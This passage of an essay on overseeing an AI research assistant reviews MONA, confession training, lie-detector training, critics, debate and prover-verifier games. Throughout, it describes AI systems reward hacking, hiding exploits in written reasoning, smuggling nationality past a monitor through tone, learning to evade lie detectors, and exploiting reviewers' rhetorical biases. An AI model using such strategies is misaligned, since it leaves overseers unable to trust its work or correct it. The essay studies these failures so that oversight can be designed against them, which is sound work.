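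The same problem could arise when an AI researcher chooses a measure of success and later develops a method that the laboratory scores on it. In proposal B, the same reviewers label the training data and the accuracy test, which makes a high score easier to reach. If training covered the whole project, the AI would be rewarded for choosing those labels when its method later scored well. Under MONA, its reward for the choice would depend only on how reviewers judged it beforehand.

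This protection depends on keeping later results out of the approval. In another of the paper's experiments, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then used each summary to decide whether to accept the application. When the researchers based approval of the summary on the decision a frozen model made from it, the trained model learned to convey the applicant's nationality indirectly. If a laboratory carries out proposals and uses the results to reward the steps behind them, its rewards are better informed, but it brings back the incentive that MONA removes. It can still use the results to evaluate the trained system.

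MONA can also keep an AI from learning good strategies that make no sense to reviewers. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to expert players, who recognised how good it was only after the game. An AI trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the much less capable systems of early 2025.

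In a third experiment, an agent in a small simulated world could block a camera and collect its reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from the behaviour of an agent that already did the task properly, and in some runs added random errors to it. With ordinary training, the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a learned model instead. With the best learned approval, the agent never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it may not have trained for long enough. The pilot doesn't establish whether learned approval would stay safe once the agent became competent.

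### A single persuasive step

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence approval of its current step, though not later rewards. They note that it could do so by convincing a reviewer that an action will turn out well. They add that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering answer is enough to earn the reward.

If the AI researcher writes a whole proposal in one step and receives one rating for it, the training is already myopic, so MONA changes nothing and eight in ten reviewers would still prefer proposal B. MONA makes a difference only when the work involves several rated actions, and it makes approval more reliable only if reviewers judge those actions better than they judge whole proposals.

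Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as reviewers can evaluate accurately. For B, approving the labels separately might expose the flaw or hide it. Paying people to mark answers is common, and it is a mistake here only because the detector has to catch lies that fool people, so a reviewer who sees the step without the goal has no reason to object. Smaller steps also need more ratings. At five steps per proposal, the roughly 100,000 ratings mentioned earlier would become about 500,000.

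Reviewers could ask the AI researcher to explain each step before they rate it. The explanations would help them understand unfamiliar work, but would also give the AI researcher another chance to persuade them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that asking for explanations can make this kind of reward hacking more likely.

### Steps that did not produce the proposal

Process-based feedback assumes that reviewers see the steps that actually led to the proposal. But a language model can settle on an answer first and then write a plausible path to it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term "implicit reward hacking" for cases where a model's written reasoning hides the exploit it used. The most serious objection to process-based feedback is that reviewers could rate every visible step correctly and still learn nothing about how the AI researcher reached its conclusion.

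Rewarding only final answers may encourage such behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that a grader that ignores the intermediate work can't distinguish a careful deduction from a guess with invented reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a related conjecture about science benchmarks, where models sometimes find the right answer by guessing and checking instead of deriving it. The proposed remedy is to penalise bad methods as well as wrong answers, but this only discourages shortcuts that the grader recognises.

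The loan experiment shows how a visible step can satisfy a reviewer and still hide something. The training data made nationality useful for predicting the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned it. After ordinary training, the summaries passed the monitor but conveyed nationality through their tone. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the summary was more negative for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. Changing only the applicant's nationality affected the decisions after ordinary training but made little difference with MONA.

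A laboratory could test an AI researcher's account of its work in the same way, by reversing the result of an experiment that supposedly justified a choice and having the AI researcher continue from there. If it still produces the same proposal, the experiment probably had little influence on the proposal. The laboratory should also rely on records that the AI researcher doesn't write, such as logs of searches and experiments, and on descriptions of the method fixed before any results come in. Such records can show which experiments the AI researcher ran, but not why it preferred one plan to another. An invented explanation should not count in a proposal's favour, but it doesn't prove that the proposal is unsound, since people also find good ideas in ways they can't reconstruct.

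Rewarding visible reasoning can make it less informative, because a model may learn to leave out whatever would lower its reward. OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was to hide the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, from automated graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses earlier OpenAI training in which some graders could see the chain of thought. A laboratory that wants to inspect its AI researcher's reasoning should likewise keep that reasoning out of the reward and rate the actions and submitted work instead.

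### Rewarding an honest confession

A developer can also ask the AI researcher to report its shortcomings after it finishes the work. OpenAI calls this report a confession and rewards it only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. A model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it earned by cheating and receives another for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to hack a reward for honesty alone than the usual reward. In the original experiments, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) found that a version of GPT-5 often confessed to misbehaviour, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

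A grader still has to decide whether a confession is honest. In a simplified version, the AI researcher gets a reward of 1 if the grader accepts its confession and 0 otherwise. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a true admission of a flaw, and c the probability that it catches the AI researcher leaving the flaw out. Admitting the flaw earns a on average, while leaving it out earns 1 − c. Honesty therefore pays when

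a + c > 1

Suppose an AI researcher has reported a test that it never ran. A grader with access to the logs might accept an admission 95% of the time and catch an omission 40% of the time. These rates sum to 1.35, which is above 1, so confessing is the better strategy. For proposal B's flaw, the grader might accept an admission 70% of the time but catch an omission only 5% of the time. That sum is 0.75, so the researcher does better by staying silent. Confessions do make the grader's job easier, because checking a flaw that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it, but that advantage isn't enough to make confessing the better strategy for proposal B.

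A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* predicts that confession training will help most while AI systems are bad at predicting which dishonest statements they can get away with. On this view, an AI might confess to flaws that no human would have found, because it can't tell which ones those are. This seems right to me, and it suggests that confessions are more useful for today's AI researchers than they will be for more capable successors.

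The AI researcher can confess only what it knows. If it wrote proposal B because such plans tend to look thorough, and never noticed the problem with the labels, an honest confession would not mention it. The laboratory must also avoid lowering a proposal's reward because of what its confession reveals, or training will discourage confessing. The method therefore gives the laboratory information about bad work without removing the incentive to produce it.

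### Training with a lie detector

A lie detector doesn't depend on the AI researcher being willing to confess. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI used one to help label responses for training. The danger is that the model learns to fool the detector and keeps lying.

Whether that happened depended on the detector's accuracy, the strength of the KL penalty and how much the model explored new responses. With GRPO, an algorithm that repeatedly generates new responses and reinforces the higher-scoring ones, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. With DPO, which learns from responses collected beforehand, deception stayed below 25% at realistic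 detection rates.

Exploration matters because it gives the model more chances to find the detector's mistakes. The researchers examined one example closely and found that the detector responded mainly to whether an answer was true, but also partly to irrelevant features. They were able to write a response by hand that exploited this weakness. A model that generates thousands of responses during training might find the same weakness without anyone intending it to.

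A laboratory that wants to train its AI researcher this way should first measure how well the detector catches the kind of lies the AI researcher would actually tell. Proposal A's detector learns from instructed lies, so it might miss many of these. Making the detector part of the reward too early could teach the AI researcher to tell the lies that the detector misses. Proposal B would also contain no lie to detect if the AI researcher believed that the plan would work. The laboratory could build a second detector from different data and never use it in training. If the two detectors agreed at first but the second began to flag proposals that the first passed, the AI researcher may have learned to evade the first.

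## Having critics attack each proposal before it is rated

Leike puts more hope in reviewers with AI assistance than in reviewers working alone. Assisted reviewers only have to be better at evaluating proposals than assisted writers are at producing them. More capable systems would write more convincing proposals, but they would also help reviewers find the flaws.

Adversarial critique can provide that help directly. A second system, or a second copy of the AI researcher, earns a reward for finding flaws in a proposal, and the reviewer reads its objections before giving a rating. In the invented case, a critic might point out the flaw in proposal B's labels. A reviewer might need a day to find that flaw alone but only a minute or two to confirm it. In the earlier counting argument, the critic adds to what the reviewer can detect.

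### Written critiques

OpenAI first tested the idea on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Reviewers then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. In some summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Reviewers found it 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them.

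The critiques did not seem to make reviewers more gullible. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of reviewers' criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. Even with help and the original text to check against, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Leike co-authored the study, and his approach depends on this trend continuing. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would continue if both the model writing the summaries and the model criticising them were trained with reinforcement learning. Their measurements also suggested that models could recognise some flawed answers without explaining the flaw. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger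 models, so a critic's failure to point out a flaw is weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT to critique computer programs. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When a model had made the errors unprompted, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's comments to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons.

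The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to programming, that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged, and a confident but mistaken critique can also lower a rating.

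The critics also invented bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. When reviewers edited the critic's draft instead of accepting it whole, the critiques contained fewer invented bugs and caught about as many real ones. A programmer can often settle a disputed bug by running the program, but a false objection to an alignment proposal may be as hard to refute as a real flaw is to find.

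Both studies used much weaker models than today's, so these catch rates are a poor guide to current critics. The way the researchers rewarded CriticGPT is still instructive.

### What the critic is rewarded for

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF on reviewers' ratings of its critiques, so its reward was a form of approval. A critic trained this way could learn to write objections that merely sound expert.

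McAleese and colleagues reduced this danger by having reviewers insert most of the bugs themselves. A reviewer who had planted a bug knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. Reviewers agreed with one another more when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

A laboratory could do the same for alignment research by asking specialists to insert flaws into sound proposals and rewarding the critic for finding them. It would need to hold back some of the flaws from training to test the critic. The critic would learn mainly to find flaws that specialists can think of, and planted bugs differ from the errors models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether ratings given with the critic's help would train a better programming model. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases from the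 ratings while introducing new ones.

Another option is to reward the critic whenever it lowers the reviewer's rating. This needs no planted flaws and gives the critic a reason to search for any weakness that the reviewer will recognise. But the critic can also earn the reward by making a sound proposal look bad, so the author needs a chance to reply.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the one that convinces a human reviewer is rewarded. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, because its defender has to defend every part of it while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

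A debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose the critic objects to proposal B's labels, and the AI researcher answers that the laboratory will train the people who mark the answers. The critic then asks how a trained person would mark a lie they believed. The reviewer can answer that question without knowing anything else about lie detectors.

The 2018 paper supports this idea with a result from complexity theory. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can check only short calculations can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The paper left open whether debate would work with human judges, and its only experiment used images of handwritten digits.

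Khan, Hughes and colleagues later tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They assigned each debater one of two answers to a question about a short story that the judge had not read. Judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging because training on approval also makes a system more persuasive. However, both debaters had become more persuasive, and each question had a known answer.

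*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Weaker language models judged stronger ones on reading, mathematics, programming, logic and questions involving images. When the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer, debate produced better judgments on every type of task. Training on approval alone resembles consultancy, because the reviewer hears only from the author. But a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time may be more misleading than an AI researcher that is usually trying to be right.

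### When two persuasive systems cancel out

If training makes both the AI researcher and its critic more persuasive, the two effects might cancel. A simple invented model shows when this would help. Let the log-odds that a reviewer accepts a proposal be

evidence + author's persuasiveness − critic's persuasiveness

Suppose the evidence counts as +1 for a sound proposal and −1 for a flawed one, and one proposal in ten is sound.

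| | Sound proposals accepted | Flawed proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and critic equally persuasive | 73% | 27% | 23% |
| Author more persuasive by 2 | 95% | 73% | 13% |
| Critic more persuasive by 2 | 27% | 5% | 39% |
| Equally persuasive, but the reviewer can't use the evidence | 50% | 50% | 10% |

When the author and critic are equally persuasive, only the evidence affects the rating. An overly persuasive critic does less harm than an overly persuasive author if the laboratory can tolerate losing good proposals, as Leike thinks it can. In the last row, the author's and critic's rhetoric also cancels out, but approval carries no information because the reviewer can't use the evidence. A critic therefore has to give the reviewer evidence that the reviewer can check, as well as balance the author's rhetoric.

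Reviewers of open alignment questions may have little confidence in their own answers. Experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had language models argue for true or false claims in conversation. When people had little confidence in their own answer, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False arguments were relatively less successful only when people were already confident of the truth. Each person heard from one system without an opponent, so the experiments show the problem a critic would have to overcome but did not test whether a critic could overcome it.

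*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when only one debater uses rhetorical tricks. Each of 369 people read an AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to hold on to the first information they receive. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Too few people saw each trick to establish that any particular one worked.

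Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. A laboratory can correct for this by showing the two sides to different reviewers in different orders.

The experiment didn't test whether a good critic could counter such tricks, because Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they added a trick, so the opponent never pointed it out. They also kept only versions that swayed at least one of six language models towards the side using the trick and pushed none away from it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using a trick agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A critic that exposed the trick might help more people resist it, although careful readers may simply have been better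 at both spotting tricks and resisting them. The researchers note that scientific arguments may work differently from detective stories.

A critic who is competing to win also has no reason to object to a slant that doesn't affect who wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any of them. A challenge succeeds only if the reported probability is wrong by more than a set tolerance. The debater can therefore skew every probability slightly in the same direction and still win. Over many rounds, the judge can learn a good deal from these small errors about a matter the debate was not supposed to address.

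An AI researcher could similarly defend a sound plan using only true examples, all chosen to make one line of research look promising. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent bias across several rounds, which would limit this selective use of examples but not prevent it. Their work is a mathematical proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often trained models would behave this way.

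### Training the author to be easy to check

Training a model to convince a checker can make its work clearer or more deceptive. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They then trained larger models, the provers, to write the solutions. A "helpful" prover learned to produce correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to produce wrong ones that fooled it. The researchers repeated the cycle so that the verifier could learn from each new round of deception.

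During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Both provers had learned to convince the same verifier, and the difference arose because only the helpful prover's reward also required a correct solution.

Training on approval alone lacks that requirement, so it rewards clarity and deception equally. A laboratory can't add the requirement for most alignment proposals because it doesn't know which ones are sound. It could run the game on research it can check by experiment and hope the AI researcher also writes clearly about everything else. But this would be hard to confirm, for the same reason that it's hard to tell whether other skills carry over from checkable research to conceptual research.

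### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail even if the reviewer is immune to rhetoric. Suppose an AI researcher supports a false claim with a 100-step argument. One step is flawed, but neither the AI researcher nor the critic can tell which. Even if the critic knows the conclusion is false, it has to choose a step to attack. If it chooses at random, it will pick the flawed step in one of every 100 debates on average and lose the rest.

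This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it emerged unplanned in debate experiments. It can arise even if an AI researcher doesn't intend to hide anything, because training will favour long arguments with many difficult steps if they win more often. The reviewer can't reject all such arguments, because some true claims need them.

One solution is to require a complete argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, this would mean explaining how and why every piece works. The original version of debate was attractive partly because it let the two sides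 examine only the piece in dispute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that advantage by changing who has to locate an error. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim, which the prover can divide again, until a person can judge what remains. If neither system can locate an error, the estimator wins.

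A simplified example shows why. Suppose an argument has 20 parts that must all be true, and neither system can tell which might be false. The estimator gives each part a probability of 90%. If the parts are independent, the whole argument has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. To raise this estimate, the prover has to identify a part that deserves a higher probability, but it doesn't know which parts are true.

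An honest prover might know that all 20 parts are true and be able to demonstrate any one of them. But doing so would show only that the estimator was 10 points too low on that part, while small doubts about all 20 have lowered its estimate for the conclusion by 88 points.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. An argument that holds if any 10 of its 20 parts are true would qualify. If the parts are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, at least 10 are almost certain to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a program that has good test coverage, where no single test has to determine whether the program works.

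The paper proves that an honest prover can always win with a stable argument if it can solve the parts. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation, whether or not the argument is stable. If a true claim has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects it, so the laboratory loses some good work but doesn't accept bad work in its place.

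These guarantees apply to an idealised game in which people answer the smallest questions correctly and training brings both systems close to their best strategies. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report correcting an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the way the preprint defined stability.

### When the smallest question still needs judgment

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both the original debate proposal and the prover-estimator paper. He also co-wrote the paper in which Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols can assess the safety of a new AI system.

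One reason is that even the smallest questions in a debate may be hard. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. In the invented case, a debate about proposal A might come down to whether the lies a model tells when instructed to resemble those a powerful model would tell without instruction. That question is narrower than the original, but experts could still disagree about it, and the theory of debate assumes that a person will answer it correctly.

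Dividing a question is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often this is true in alignment research. It is probably true of proposal B, whose flaw becomes obvious once the debate turns to the labels. For proposal A, the debate would mostly help the reviewer see which experiment to run next.

The answers also have to be put back together. Many debates assume that a conclusion follows if every step is true, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities. Suppose it depends on ten claims that must all be true, and separate debates correctly give each a probability of 90%. The probability that all ten are true could still be very different:

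| How the ten claims are connected | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 35% |
| They are all true or all false together | 90% |
| Exactly one is always false, and each is equally likely to be the false one | 0% |

The reviewer therefore needs to know how the claims are connected, which the ten debates don't show. A critic could look for assumptions that the claims share, but a critic trained on the same data as the AI researcher may make the same assumptions.

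Bowkis and colleagues propose two experiments that address parts of this problem. In one, a team instructs an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team uses AI to help find them. This would show which kinds of errors survive review. In the other, an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new papers and is rewarded according to how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would then have less to read and fewer connections to track. But if the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, accurate new papers would reproduce their mistaken conclusions.

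### When an AI reviewer weighs the arguments

Human reviewers can't read a critique of every proposal during training, so a developer may also use a language model to weigh the arguments. Such a model has its own biases. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had AI reviewers assess 100 human-written machine learning papers and AI-written papers on the same topics. The reviewers accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

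No one had run the experiments in the AI-written papers, so the reported results were the AI's predictions. This alone is reason for caution about the reviewers' high scores. The researchers also asked people to compare 15 pairs of papers where the AI reviewers had most strongly preferred the AI-written one. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. People therefore didn't share the AI reviewers' strongest preferences, but the sample is small and covers only extreme cases, so it doesn't show which set of papers was better overall.

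Part of the bias came from style. When a language model reworded 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing their content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. If such a reviewer supplied the reward, an AI researcher could earn a higher reward without doing better research.

A bias against critical language may be even more damaging for alignment research. Human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts contained more words about risks, bias or limitations, but AI-written papers with more of these words scored higher, apparently because they discussed these subjects in a positive tone. Proposal A's frank list of limits might therefore lower its rating, and training could teach the AI researcher to leave the list out or make the limits sound like strengths.

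AI reviewers can still be useful as critics. When Li and colleagues used AI reviewers' comments to revise AI-written papers, people found improvements on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could address. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues described earlier, automatic reviewers also identified many of the problems that human reviewers later found in the agents' papers. A developer should therefore use an AI reviewer's specific objections, which someone can check, more than its overall score.

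### Measuring what a critic adds

A laboratory can test a critic by adding it to the planted-flaw test. In the invented results for the trained AI researcher, reviewers accepted 62 of 100 sound proposals and 45 of 100 flawed ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reading a critique first leads reviewers to reject 60% of the flawed proposals they would otherwise have accepted, and 10% of the sound ones. Suppose also that when the laboratory trains the AI researcher against this critic and repeats the test, the 60% falls to 20%.

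| | No critic | With the critic | After training against the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 62 | about 56 | about 56 |
| Flawed proposals accepted | 45 | 18 | 36 |
| Share of accepted proposals that are sound | 58% | 76% | 61% |
| The same share if only one proposal in ten were sound | 13% | 26% | 15% |

At first, the critic removes many more flawed proposals than sound ones, but most of that benefit disappears after training. The AI researcher is rewarded based on ratings given after the critique, so training encourages it to present flaws in ways the critic overlooks.

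A falling catch rate on the AI researcher's ordinary proposals would be harder to interpret, because the AI researcher may have improved by no longer making the mistakes that the critic can detect. The critic would then catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws. In the planted-flaw test, the AI researcher writes up the same flawed outlines each time, so a falling catch rate suggests that it has become better at concealing the flaws.

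The laboratory can keep training the critic while the AI researcher changes, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier. This will require newly planted flaws, ideally including some that long reviews have recently found in the AI researcher's own work. If the critic learns only from the reviewers' ratings, it cannot learn about flaws the reviewers keep missing.

Several critics could do better than one if they noticed different things. For 90% of accepted proposals to be sound, the earlier target, reviewers had to be 81 times as likely to accept a sound proposal as a flawed one. With the new critic in the example, they are about 3 times as likely. Five critics of the same quality would raise this ratio to about 79 if they made their mistakes independently, but reviewers would also reject 41% of the sound proposals they would otherwise have accepted. Five copies of the same model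 would fall far short of that ratio, because if one copy missed a flaw, the others usually would too.
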